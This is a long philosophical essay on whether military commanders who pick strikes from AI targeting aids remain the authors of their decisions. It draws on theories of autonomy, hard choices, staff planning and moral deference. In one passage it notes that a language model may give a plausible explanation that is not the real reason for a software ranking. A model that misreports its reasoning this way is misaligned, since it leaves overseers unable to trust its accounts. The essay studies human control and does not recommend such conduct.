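Raz explains adequacy with two examples. In the first, a man has fallen into a pit with enough food and water to survive. He can decide when to eat, when to sleep and which wall to lean against, but none of these choices matters much. In the second, a hounded woman has the opposite problem, because she can think only about how to stay alive. Neither would become autonomous by gaining more options of the same kind, such as a hundred more ways for the man to arrange his day or more hiding places for the woman.

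Adequate options therefore have to be varied. They should include lasting choices as well as trivial ones, and let people use the capacities they have an innate drive to use, such as moving around and imagining things. They also mustn't be dominated by the need to protect the life one already has. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers, the pianist's options are inadequate even if life without the piano would be satisfactory.

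Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, agrees that more options are not always better. People have good reason to close off some options, for instance by marrying, and others can distract them from their plans. But Wall thinks adequacy is too low a standard. If Henry already has an adequate range of options, concern for his autonomy still gives us a reason to offer him another that would interest him, though the burden on others may be too great. Wall therefore asks which set of options is best for a particular person, which depends partly on that person's history. A man who has built his life around a family farm needs to be able to go on farming, however many other jobs are open to him.

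Raz also held that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good, so that people lose nothing of value when bad options disappear. Enoch's *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) concludes that these claims are too strong. Wall has similar doubts and suggests that deliberately rejecting a worthless option can add to someone's autonomy.

### From a whole life to one decision

These requirements may not apply to a strike. Raz judges the autonomy of lives first, and a commander who freely chose a military career doesn't stop being autonomous because one target list was poor. Officers accept narrow options when they take on the role, and Wall counts binding commitments among the ways people live on their own terms. No target list could exercise all of a person's innate drives, nor should it. The most serious difficulty is that Wall values options because they make the chooser's own life go better,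 but in targeting, the people in the targeted building have the most at stake.

However, lives consist largely of decisions, and Burra notes that Raz also recognizes autonomy as a capacity that someone has at a particular time. Wall accepts that a single choice can be autonomous, such as a patient's refusal of treatment. The man in the pit has plenty to choose from but nothing worth deciding, and the same could be true of someone at a screen for just one morning.

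Raz's general idea seems to apply to a commander's choice, but his test of innate drives does not. When someone decides in a role, the options should differ in the things the role requires them to judge. A commander has to judge whether force is needed at all, when to use it, against what, and how much harm to civilians to accept. If the options differ only in which object to hit, the commander exercises little of that judgment. This standard extends Raz's view, and it rests on the commander's duty to other people instead of the commander's well-being.

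### Twelve strikes or three different options

A commander who can approve or reject each of twelve nominations has 4,096 combinations available. Another commander has one target, a launcher in an orchard, and three options: strike it tonight, keep a drone over it until the farm workers have gone home, or leave it alone. The first commander has far more options, but they differ only in which targets are struck. The second can decide whether and when to strike, so the smaller set may be more adequate.

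The first commander can also decide not to strike, since one of the 4,096 combinations is to reject everything. But the screen shows a label, a score and footage for every strike, and nothing about what the army would gain or lose by waiting. Wall points out that people need options they see as worth pursuing. To make waiting such an option, the screen would need more than a "reject" button, for example a row saying that a drone is free until dawn and that the workers leave at dusk.

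Even a good set of three options could be better. If the radio mast would also stop the rockets, adding it would improve the commander's set, just as one more option would improve Henry's. But each added option takes time to study, so the best set may be smaller for a commander with ten minutes than for one with a day.

If the software removes every hospital from the list, Raz would say that the commander has lost nothing of value. Wall might reply that a commander who could have struck a hospital and refused has shown restraint that a commander who never saw the option could not show. But Wall also distinguishes an interest in having an option from a claim to have it, and no interest in showing restraint could justify nominating a hospital. The command post in the apartment block is different, because the commander's job is to judge whether striking it would be wrong.

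### Options that never appear

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes automation bias from the "triage trap", two failures that people often confuse. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software shows only one of the plausible targets, and the commander can only approve or refuse it.

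The Patriot crews who helped shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 made the first mistake. They had human observations that contradicted the system's automated classifications, but they trusted the classifications. Talbert thinks the reports on Lavender fit the triage trap better, because alternatives to a strike either didn't reach the reviewers or were available only in name. In a training exercise that Talbert describes, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a role-player who left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise. The system moved that camera's feed below more confident matches, and an analyst found him only by rewinding the footage after another sensor suggested he had gone. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not as proof, but it shows how an option can disappear without any malfunction.

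The distinction matters for remedies. Training officers to be skeptical may help them with the options they can see, but it won't tell them what is missing. Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show alternative targets or competing explanations, even if that takes longer. (Talbert also proposes changes to the interface, which belong with other tools for supporting judgment.)

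*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross that found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. This is some evidence against the assumption that people simply obey machines, but it does not address the triage trap, because someone can be wary of every recommendation on the screen and still know nothing about the mast.

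### The option of holding fire

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that a large supply of targets can weaken restraint even if every target is lawful. The law of war doesn't oblige an army to attack everything it may lawfully attack. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and strike more targets. In Shereshevsky's example, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. With that many targets, an army could come much closer to attacking everything the law allows.

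Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical, and whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without such systems remains an open question. Its implications for authorship are mixed. An army shows no restraint by leaving a building standing if it never found it, but once the building is on the list, sparing it is a decision the commander can author. However, the commander must now make that decision fifty times a day, probably with superiors who can see how many lawful targets remain.

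Shereshevsky and Shany consider presuming that a strike assisted by such software is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. They also consider allowing strikes that harm civilians only when the target is high-value. Either rule would take some decisions away from the commander, and Shereshevsky warns that such rules could encourage the other side to place more of its forces among civilians. But they would still protect civilians when an officer, tired after many decisions, might fail to refuse a strike.

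### When reasons do not rank the options

Even a commander with good options can find that the reasons don't settle which is best. Suppose the launcher in the orchard is about to move. Striking it tonight would protect the town it has been firing on. Following it would lead to the store that supplies six launchers, but the town would face another night of rockets. Both options are lawful, and a thoughtful commander might find neither better.

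They are not equally good either, according to an argument that Chang (2017) sets out in *Hard Choices*. Applied to this case, it runs as follows:

1. Neither striking nor following is better.
2. Following with two extra hours of drone time is better than following without them.
3. Following with the extra hours is still not better than striking.
4. If striking and following were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other.
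5. So they are not equally good.

Many philosophers call such options incommensurable. Chang uses that word more narrowly, for things that no common unit can measure, and points out that a choice between them can be easy. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement clearly adds more to someone's well-being. She calls the options in hard cases "on a par", meaning that they are comparable and there is a real difference in value between them, but the difference doesn't favor either one.

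Critics suspect that such choices are hard only because people lack information or because words like "better" are vague. Chang replies that someone who has tasted both lemon sorbet and apple pie may have all the information needed and still find neither tastier. But she admits that certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are higher. Many wartime choices that look like this may really be cases of ignorance that another hour of surveillance would settle.

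Where options really are on a par, Chang thinks people can either commit or drift. They commit when they put themselves behind some feature of an option, such as protecting the town, and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. They drift when they take an option without standing behind it, perhaps because it is the easiest. Neither is irrational, but only committing gives them most reason to choose the option they take. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski 2023) makes the stronger claim that in hard choices "we are not detectives but authors."

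Commitment works better for choosing a career than for deciding on a strike. The people in the town could reasonably object if a commander let the rockets fall for another night and explained that this was the kind of officer he wanted to be. Kozlovski allows that companies and societies can make such commitments too. An army could decide in advance that protecting a town under fire comes first, and its commanders would then answer for how they applied that policy. On Chang's view, a commitment counts only where the other reasons are on a par, so it can't make an unlawful strike acceptable.

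### Why this troubles accounts of human control

Kozlovski later argued that such cases expose a gap in the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. If the relevant human reasons don't favor either option, even a system that tracks them perfectly has no basis for recommending one. Restricting the system to good reasons, as Veluwenkamp proposed, doesn't help, because the reasons that fail to settle the choice are often good ones. Giving each reason a numerical value would produce an answer, but the unit used to compare them would be invented.

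Kozlovski gives the example of an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages or bad conditions. Officers in the past have both negotiated with mutineers and executed them. Justice, deterrence and reconciliation all matter, and Kozlovski finds it absurd to think that a formula could calculate the best response. That seems right for choosing among defensible responses, but a program could still help the officer rule out indefensible ones.

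Explaining the software's recommendation to the person responsible may not be enough for tracing. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to patient A because of A's age. If other considerations favor patient B just as reasonably, the doctor knows a reason for choosing A but not why that reason should prevail. Kozlovski adds that people who see good reasons on both sides may be less inclined to challenge a recommendation, and so lose some of their ownership of the decision. A commander may therefore be most likely to defer to the software when there are good reasons on both sides, even though such cases leave the most room for the commander's own judgment.

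### What a single score leaves out

Suppose a targeting aid rates each option from 0 to 1 for protection tonight and for lasting effect. Striking the launcher gets 0.8 and 0.3, and following it gets 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the commander sees striking ranked first, with 0.55 to 0.50 for following. If the weight on protection tonight falls to 0.4 and the weight on lasting effect rises to 0.6, the commander sees following ranked first, with 0.56 to 0.50 for striking.

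Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains why better weights wouldn't solve the problem. With a single score, either one of any two options is better or they are equal. The two options here tie at a weight of about 0.45, but a few more minutes of drone time would make following score higher. The formula can therefore represent a tie, but not two options that stay unranked when one improves slightly.

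The ranking hides that the choice was open, so the commander has no reason to stop and decide what to stand for. If the commander approves the strike because it scored 0.55, whoever set the weights gave priority to tonight's safety. The commander also can't give an investigator the full explanation they are owed. "It scored higher" suggests that the alternative was worse, when the honest answer would have been that both were defensible and the commander chose to protect the town.

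Showing every option that no other option beats on all counts wouldn't identify hard choices either. Wang notes that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both pass that test, because having cake is better on one count. Wang suggests using several scoring formulas, each with a different but permissible set of weights. The system ranks one option above another if all the formulas agree, and treats the choice as hard if they disagree. With weights of 0.4 and 0.5 on protection tonight, the formulas disagree about the launcher, and they still disagree if the lasting effect of following rises from 0.80 to 0.82. Wang doesn't test whether the method is practical. As with rankings shown side by side, too narrow a range of weights could also make a hard choice look easy.

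### Chang's proposal to hand hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that engineers design machines to recognize hard choices. A machine facing one should, in a passage Wang quotes, "halt its processing and await human input". Chang would not let it toss a coin, because she thinks that is acceptable when options are uncertain or can't be compared, but not when they are on a par. Wang disagrees about minor choices, such as whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but agrees that a coin toss is often inappropriate when much is at stake.

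Chang's chapter is mainly about machines that make choices for people, and it mentions autonomous weapons as a case where armies already require human input. A targeting aid already waits for a human to approve each strike. Chang's proposal would add a warning that the reasons don't settle the matter, ideally before the commander sees any ranking. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports Chang's view that a machine might predict how a person would commit, but the prediction can't replace the commitment. By that standard, software that learned which option a commander usually prefers and ranked it first would still leave the commander out of the choice.

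Such systems are at an early stage. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang's team is developing tools to identify hard choices and bring in human input. She told Cherwell in *Ruth Chang* (2026) that the necessary changes would be expensive.

Wang mainly objects that handing over every hard choice would defeat the purpose of many automated systems, especially where decisions must be fast, and names military uses among the likely examples. Kozlovski likewise warns that a system that made no recommendation in hard cases could be of little use if such cases are common. The objection is weaker for a planned strike than for missile defense, where survival may depend on a few seconds.

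Halting has consequences even in the orchard. If the launcher leaves in four minutes and nobody has answered by then, the strike is no longer possible, and the drone will follow it only if someone arranged that beforehand. A commander with 20 seconds may also see the warning and still default to whichever option needs only one click.

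## Courses of action prepared by human staff

Commanders rarely think up all their own options, with or without software. Usually a staff works out two or three courses of action, each of them a complete plan, and the commander picks one. Defenders of targeting aids can appeal to this as a precedent:

1. Commanders have long chosen among options that other people prepared.
2. Commanders are the authors of those decisions.
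3. Curation by software is like curation by a staff in every respect that matters to authorship.
4. So commanders who choose from machine-built options are authors too.

The first premise is plainly true. Commanders influence the options before they choose, which supports the second premise better than the fact that armies hold them responsible for what they order. Being accountable for an order doesn't prove that the commander is its author.

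### How a US Army staff prepares a decision

The US Army calls its planning method the military decision-making process. According to the Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, the process is part of Field Manual 5-0, the Army's planning manual, whose current edition dates from November 2024. The Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a guide for staff officers, describes it step by step.

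The staff first drafts a statement of the problem, which the commander approves or changes. According to the guide, the way people formulate a problem leads them to particular solutions. A staff that has to "destroy the rocket crews" will propose attacks, while one that has to stop rockets from hitting the town may also suggest cutting the crews' supply road.

The commander then gives planning guidance, which can name plans to study, rule others out and set how many the staff should develop. It can also cover acceptable risk, civilian casualties and places that nobody may strike. Around the same time, the commander approves the criteria for comparing the plans and, where needed, their weights. The guide recommends settling the criteria before anyone analyzes the plans, since an officer who favors one plan could otherwise choose criteria that suit it. Its sample criteria are casualties taken,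 the time the enemy needs to reach a certain line, and the number of changes to the unit's organization. They do not include harm to civilians, so a commander who wants that to count may have to add it.

Next the staff develops the plans and screens them against five criteria. A plan is feasible if the unit has the time and resources for it, and acceptable if the likely gain justifies the losses and risk. It is suitable if it accomplishes the mission as the commander intends, distinguishable if it differs substantially from the other plans, and complete if it covers the whole operation. Marine Corps University teaches the same five, followed by a second set that the commander chooses. Twelve strikes that differ only in which object they hit would probably fail the distinguishability test, which resembles the earlier point about adequate options.

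The staff then tests each plan in a war game. An intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win, a civil affairs officer assesses the effects on civilians, and a legal adviser covers the law of war. Afterwards the staff compares the plans, often in a table of weighted scores, and recommends one. The commander can accept it, choose another, modify one or propose a new one. If the commander rejects them all, the staff starts again.

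The commander with the twelve nominations did none of this. Engineers had already chosen the weights and the cut-off, and rejecting all twelve would not have started a new search. Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that power in war increasingly comes from structuring choices, and that humans should therefore influence a decision as it is formed, evaluated and executed, not mainly at one point. By that standard, approving nominations is a poor substitute for guiding the search that produces them.

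Real staffs often fall short of the doctrine. Army trainers who observe division exercises typically see plans go from development straight to targeting without a war game, according to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026). According to the staff guide, some units also have no legal adviser or civil affairs officer, and leaders may have to give those jobs to someone else.

### Throwaway options

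Human staffs also steer commanders. Lance Brender (2025), a retired Army major who taught the planning process, writes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* that staffs are used to producing the plan the commander has asked for, plus "two throwaways". He objects that this wastes useful work, because a sound plan that the commander doesn't choose can still serve as a fallback or a believable deception.

In Brender's case, the commander has already decided, and the three-way choice is a formality. The commander may still be the author of the plan, though nobody has seriously tested the plan. If the staff only guesses what the commander wants, the plan may reflect a preference that the commander would have dropped after hearing a good alternative. Alternatively, the staff may have its own favorite and add two bad plans to make it look better.

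A throwaway plan can affect the result even if nobody would choose it. One scoring method in the Army guide gives the best plan on each criterion 100 points and the worst 0, scores the others in proportion, and adds up the points. Suppose a staff compares air strikes on the rocket crews with a ground raid, using two equally weighted criteria. An officer then adds a third plan, either to shell the district or to lay siege.

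| Plan | Hours until the rockets stop | Expected civilian deaths | Score with two plans | Score with shelling added | Score with siege added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes | 6 | 12 | 100 | 175 | 100 |
| Raid | 18 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| Shelling | 12 | 42 | – | 50 | – |
| Siege | 66 | 7 | – | – | 50 |

When the air strikes and the raid are the only two plans, their scores are tied. Adding shelling, which would kill far more people, makes the air strikes' 12 deaths look moderate, and the air strikes win easily. Adding the siege instead, which takes far longer, makes the raid's 18 hours look quick, and the raid wins. The facts about the air strikes and the raid are the same in each case. Shelling should have failed the screening, since it is slower than the air strikes and kills more civilians, but a staff that feels it must show three plans might keep it.

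Honest staffs make mistakes with such tables as well. Captain Jonathan Schropfer writes in *Army Chemical Review* that weighting criteria badly is a common mistake and leads to wrong results. Another method ranks the plans on each criterion and adds the ranks, and the Army guide warns that this can treat a gallon of fuel as equal to a casualty. The guide tells staffs to show commanders the raw figures along with the scores. The first two columns of the table show that neither throwaway has changed the real choice.

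The second premise is true of some staff-prepared decisions and doubtful for others. A commander who set the criteria and saw the raw figures has a good claim to authorship, but one who saw only "175, 100, 50" is in much the same position as a commander given a machine's ranking.

### Multiple advocacy and red teams

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a remedy for a similar problem in the White House, where advisers could agree on a recommendation before the president heard any alternatives. Under his proposal, which he called multiple advocacy, advisers who really disagree argue for their options in front of the president, who joins the debate and then decides.

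George recognized that such debates can be lopsided unless the advisers have roughly comparable influence, information and skill in argument, and there is enough time for debate. He also wanted a "custodian" of the process to help weak advocates and bring in views that nobody represents. The custodian should not promote a policy of their own, because they could use their control of the debate to favor it. In the running example, a custodian might notice that several officers are arguing for targets and nobody is arguing for waiting until the farm workers go home.

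Armies also use red teams, groups that examine a plan from an enemy's or ally's point of view. The Army guide describes the red team as an independent means of exploring alternatives, though not every unit has one. Independence matters because officers who have spent two days on a plan may no longer notice what it leaves out.

Software could easily imitate both remedies, though neither helps a commander who has no time to listen. A language model, a program that produces text in response to questions and instructions, can write the case for and against each option within seconds. But if every case draws on the same twelve nominations, none will include the radio mast that fell below the cut-off. A second system from a different developer, using different data, would be closer to a red team.

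### What a commander can ask of a staff officer

The third premise depends on whether software can support the commander's own judgment the way a staff does. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI system at 2:47 a.m. The confidence score is 0.94, and the commander has 90 seconds. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, and the legal officer answers after thinking for two seconds.

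Nobody had prepared either of them for that question. The legal officer could answer it because he knew the law and understood why the commander was asking. But the commander had never met the allied analysts who had spent sixteen hours building the case against the target, and could reach them only by radio. Human preparation therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can question the people who did the work.

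Current systems can do part of this. US forces already used a language model alongside Maven in the war with Iran. Such a model can explain in plain language what supports a nomination, answer follow-up questions, and describe how the ranking would change under other weights. It may do so faster and more patiently than a tired captain.

The system's explanation for its ranking may not be the real one. If separate software did the ranking, the language model may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with it. Staff officers also make up reasons after the fact, but an analyst can rerun software. If the stated reason for ranking the raid first is that families live above the command post, the analyst can remove the families from the data and see whether the ranking changes, which nobody can do with an officer's memory. But the test takes time and can't reveal a record that was never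 in the data.

Legal duty is harder to match. A staff officer who conceals the families from the commander can face a court-martial, and the commander can order the officer to go back and check. Software can't owe a duty or suffer a punishment. Its developer can be liable, but usually works outside the chain of command and wasn't there that morning. The lack of a duty doesn't in itself make the choice less the commander's own. It matters to authorship mainly because a duty gives officers a reason to mention, unasked, what the commander needs to know. (Whether a commander should trust an adviser without such a duty is a further question.)

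Software can reproduce a human staff's dissent to some extent. Under the Army guide, a staff with a significant disagreement should tell the commander and discuss it. An officer can also object that everyone is answering the wrong question. A program can show that two rankings conflict, and a language model can raise objections or refuse a task. But the model's developers influence when it objects, and the army may be able to change when it does so through the settings. Officers can also withhold objections out of fear, particularly if the commander rates their performance.

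### Speed and the DASH experiments

Human planning is slow enough for a commander to take part. In *Large-scale*, Army trainers describe a division planning process that takes about two days in all if the planning cell has enough people. That gives the commander time to think, meet the planners and correct the guidance.

The US Air Force tested much faster planning in 2025 in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The first took place in Las Vegas in April, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. In the second, that summer, seven teams built software to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. In initial results reported in the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management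 Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with about the same accuracy. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

Major General Robert Claude gave reporters somewhat different figures, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. The software therefore averaged 0.8 seconds per option and the human team 320 seconds, which may explain why Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software was about 400 times faster. Claude added that not all the software's plans would work, so a human would have to check them for the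 foreseeable future.

Results in the third experiment were better. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that US, Canadian and British operators worked with software that planned whole sequences of actions, accounting for risk, fuel, timing and routes. The software took less than a minute, while humans took about 19 minutes. The best system's options were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the humans. Although this compares the best machine with typical human performance, and staff had to simulate the weather by hand, the gap is large and counts against any assumption that human staffs offer commanders better options. One initially skeptical American lieutenant called some of the outputs 80 percent solutions and a good starting point.

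These figures measure whether a plan would work, not whether the commander helped form it or understood why it came first. They also don't show how different the options were. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave the example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions. These options are useful to a pilot, but the decision to bomb is the same in all of them.

Software can also produce more solutions than a person has time to check. In the second experiment, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 50 hours to check 6,000 solutions. Another program would probably have to reduce the 300 to a handful, and the commander would again depend on a cut-off. If people spend the remaining time checking that the plans are workable, they may have little left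 for deciding which plan is right.

### How far the precedent reaches

A commander who chooses among plans written by staff can still be the decision's author, because the commander sets the guidance and the criteria, can question the planners, and can send them back to start again. Choosing from a prepared list doesn't by itself make a commander the author. Most of what makes choosing among staff plans acceptable is missing when a targeting aid has fixed weights and a hidden cut-off, or when a staff presents its preferred plan beside two that were never serious options.

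A better aid could have many of these features. The commander could state the aim and the limits before the search begins, see the raw figures, and ask for plans of a different kind. Software might make it easier to ask for different plans, since a commander is more likely to reject every plan if new ones take eight seconds instead of two days. But new plans will help only if the commander has had time to work out what was wrong with the earlier ones.

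## Relying on a good adviser and giving up judgment

In the US Air Force's third planning experiment, the best software's plans were valid about twice as often as the human operators' plans. A commander who knows such figures might well decide to follow the software. That would be deference, which means adopting another's judgment because one believes the source is more reliable. People routinely defer to doctors, maps and weather forecasts, and would often be foolish not to. But commanders have a duty to judge some questions themselves, and a commander who defers on one of those abdicates that duty.

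### Following a better judge

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought that obeying any authority was abdication. He held that rational people have a duty always to act on their own assessment of right and wrong, so they may never do something just because an authority told them to. Joseph Raz disagreed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out his reply. Under his "normal justification thesis", one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to act better on the reasons she already has by following the first's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

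In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well will probably do better by following the board than by deciding each morning whether her inflatable slide is in anyone's way. Raz adds that the board should base its rules mainly on reasons the members already have. Once the board has ruled, the rule replaces the members' own reasons for and against inflatable toys rather than being weighed alongside them. Raz calls this pre-emption and compares it to a court judgment that stops the parties from arguing the same case again.

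A commander already has reason to hit rocket launchers and spare farm trucks. If a targeting aid can tell them apart better than the commander can, following its labels serves the commander's own aims. Pre-emption also replaces only some of a person's reasons. A manager's instruction can replace an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, a label could settle whether an object is a launcher without replacing the commander's reason not to strike it while children are standing next to it.

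Raz answers Wolff that people can decide, on reflection, to stop deciding certain things case by case. Gur (2024) replies in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* that this doesn't remove the conflict between authority and autonomy, because one aspect of a person's autonomy still gives way to another. That seems right about the commander, who gains accuracy by deferring but loses some say over the particular case.

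Raz himself makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Government psychologists might choose better friends for Alf than he would, but he should still choose his own. Unlike Alf's friendships, a strike is not the decider's own affair, so if commanders must judge some questions in person, they must owe that to other people.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that the thesis makes authority too easy to acquire. A client may do better by following a financial adviser, but the adviser has no right to demand obedience. Likewise, a targeting aid's good record gives a commander reason to rely on it, but overruling it is not disobedience.

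In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Linda Zagzebski (2014) applies Raz's ideas to belief. She argues that I should let someone's belief replace my own reasons if I conscientiously judge that this makes me more likely to believe what is true and avoid what is false. She counts even satellite navigation as an authority in this sense, though she accepts that trust makes authority between people stronger. So a commander can rely on software that owes nobody a duty, as a driver relies on a navigation system. But testing then has to provide the assurance that would come partly from a staff officer's duty of honesty.

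### Whether anyone can borrow a moral judgment

Relying on others for moral verdicts is more controversial. *A defense of moral deference* (Enoch, 2014) starts from a duty to minimize the risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. If someone else is more likely than I am to be right about a moral question, following that person lowers the risk. Enoch concludes that moral deference is sometimes required, and even admirable. A commander who knows that losing soldiers makes him careless of civilians might do well to let the legal adviser decide after such a loss.

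Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains what can still be wrong with relying on a good adviser. She objects to adopting a bare moral verdict, such as "it is wrong to eat animals", on someone's word. She doesn't object to trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer, or to taking moral advice and assessing it critically. Adopting a bare verdict may give you knowledge, but it doesn't give you moral understanding, which for Hills is a set of abilities. A commander who understands why a strike on the apartment block would be wrong can follow someone else's explanation and give one in his or her own words. Such a commander can also work out the verdict from the facts and the reasons from the verdict, and do the same in a similar case, for instance if two families lived upstairs instead of eight. People develop these abilities through practice and can't easily pass them on by telling.

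Hills also argues that an action has moral worth only if it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right. In an example from Kant, one shopkeeper gives correct change out of duty and another out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but didn't act for the reasons that make honesty right. A commander who rejects a strike because the screen shows "harm excessive" is in much the same position.

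Julia Markovits argues that a patient who takes a medicine on a doctor's advice does the right thing for the right reason, and that acting on moral testimony can be similar. Hills replies that this view makes it hard to distinguish the doctor's expertise from the patient's trust.

The two sides partly agree about what people should do. Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgment should sometimes find someone with better judgment and do what that person says. She quotes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but often fails to recognize it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why. Robert Howell thinks that deference can leave a moral belief cut off from a person's feelings and other beliefs. But in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, he allows that deferring could be less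 than ideal and still almost always right, if people would be likely to do wrong without it.

The family in the apartment block would surely agree with Howell, since they care more about being spared than about whether the commander's refusal has moral worth. Hills's argument therefore doesn't show that a commander must never defer on a moral question, but it does show how deference affects authorship. If the commander approves the strike because the screen shows "harm acceptable", and the family dies, the commander can't explain to the survivors why the attack was worth those deaths.

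### Facts, values and a score that combines them

Whether an object is a rocket launcher is a factual question, so engineers can compare the software's answers with known cases. If its record is good, a commander can rely on it without understanding how image recognition works. But whether the expected civilian harm is excessive is an evaluative question, with no agreed set of correct answers to test against. Engineers could compare the software's answers with those of experienced commanders and lawyers, but a close match would only show that the software agrees with those people, who may disagree with one another or share a mistake.

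Hills notes that there are no accredited moral experts, but points out that we need only find someone who is right about the question at hand. Zagzebski thinks people can justify taking moral beliefs on authority in the same way as factual ones, though she agrees with Hills that testimony can't provide moral understanding. Baril, in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, objects that working out one's own moral beliefs may be part of living well. That gives a private person a better reason than a commander to avoid relying on someone else's moral judgment.

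In practice the two kinds of question are easy to confuse, because both can be answered with a number. The number of people in a building is a matter of fact, but deciding how many deaths would be too many takes judgment. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, accepts that decision-support tools can help to protect civilians but warns that they may reduce the legal judgment to a calculation. In one of her examples, which predates today's software, US forces set a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. The cutoff was never meant as a legal limit, but a commander with a cutoff of ten and an estimate of eight could easily take the moral question as settled. The Pentagon had dropped the cutoff from its doctrine by 2018.

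A single confidence score can hide the difference completely. Suppose an aid multiplies the probability that a label is correct by a rating, from 0 to 1, of how acceptable the civilian harm would be:

strike score = probability of correct label × acceptability of harm

One nomination is almost certainly a launcher but stands beside a clinic, so it scores 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.72. Another is in an empty field but may be a farm truck, so it scores 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72. The commander should think hard about the clinic in the first case and look again at the footage in the second, but cannot distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

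Suppose that the commander approves everything above 0.74, and a sharper picture removes all doubt that the object by the clinic is a launcher. Its score rises to 0.75 and the strike goes ahead, although the patients are in as much danger as before. An army that has tested only the labels may also come to trust the whole score, including a harm rating that nobody has tested. Separate numbers would let the commander defer to the machine on the label and still judge the harm personally.

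### Six errors caught and nine targets lost

Deferring to an aid on a purely factual question still involves a moral judgment, because striking something that isn't a launcher harms different people than sparing a real one. Suppose an aid labels 100 objects as launchers and is wrong about ten. A commander who defers completely strikes all 100. A commander who checks each object independently catches six of the errors but also rejects nine real launchers.

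| | Full deference | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful strikes | 10 | 4 |
| Launchers struck | 90 | 81 |
| Launchers missed | 0 | 9 |
| Mistakes in total | 10 | 13 |

If the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible, deference is better. But let *W* be the harm done by a wrongful strike and *M* the harm done by missing a real launcher. The total harm is then 10*W* with deference and 4*W* + 9*M* with checking, so checking is better if 6*W* is greater than 9*M*, that is, if a wrongful strike is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed launcher. Many people would put the ratio far higher. But the harm from a missed launcher isn't only military, because the launcher may kill people in the town tonight.

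The ratio is a moral judgment that the aid's accuracy can't settle, but accuracy does change how high the ratio must be for checking to be worthwhile. Suppose only one label in 100 is wrong, and the commander still catches 60 percent of errors and rejects 10 percent of real launchers. For every 100 labels, checking now prevents an average of 0.6 wrongful strikes and loses 9.9 launchers, so a wrongful strike would have to count 16.5 times as much as a lost launcher. A commander who sets the ratio at ten should check the first aid's labels and defer to the second aid.

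The example also shows why Raz and Zagzebski want the authority's judgment to replace one's own. The commander disagrees with the aid about 15 nominations, and the aid is right about nine of them. So a commander who wants the most correct answers should stick with the aid even when he or she feels sure it is wrong. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticizes this "Hobbesian" approach, in which people set aside all their earlier reasons. The example partly supports this criticism, because the commander's doubts are informative. The aid is wrong about six of the 15 disputed labels (40 percent) and four of the other 85 (just under 5 percent). A commander who cares more about wrongful strikes than about missed launchers has good reason to take those doubts into account.

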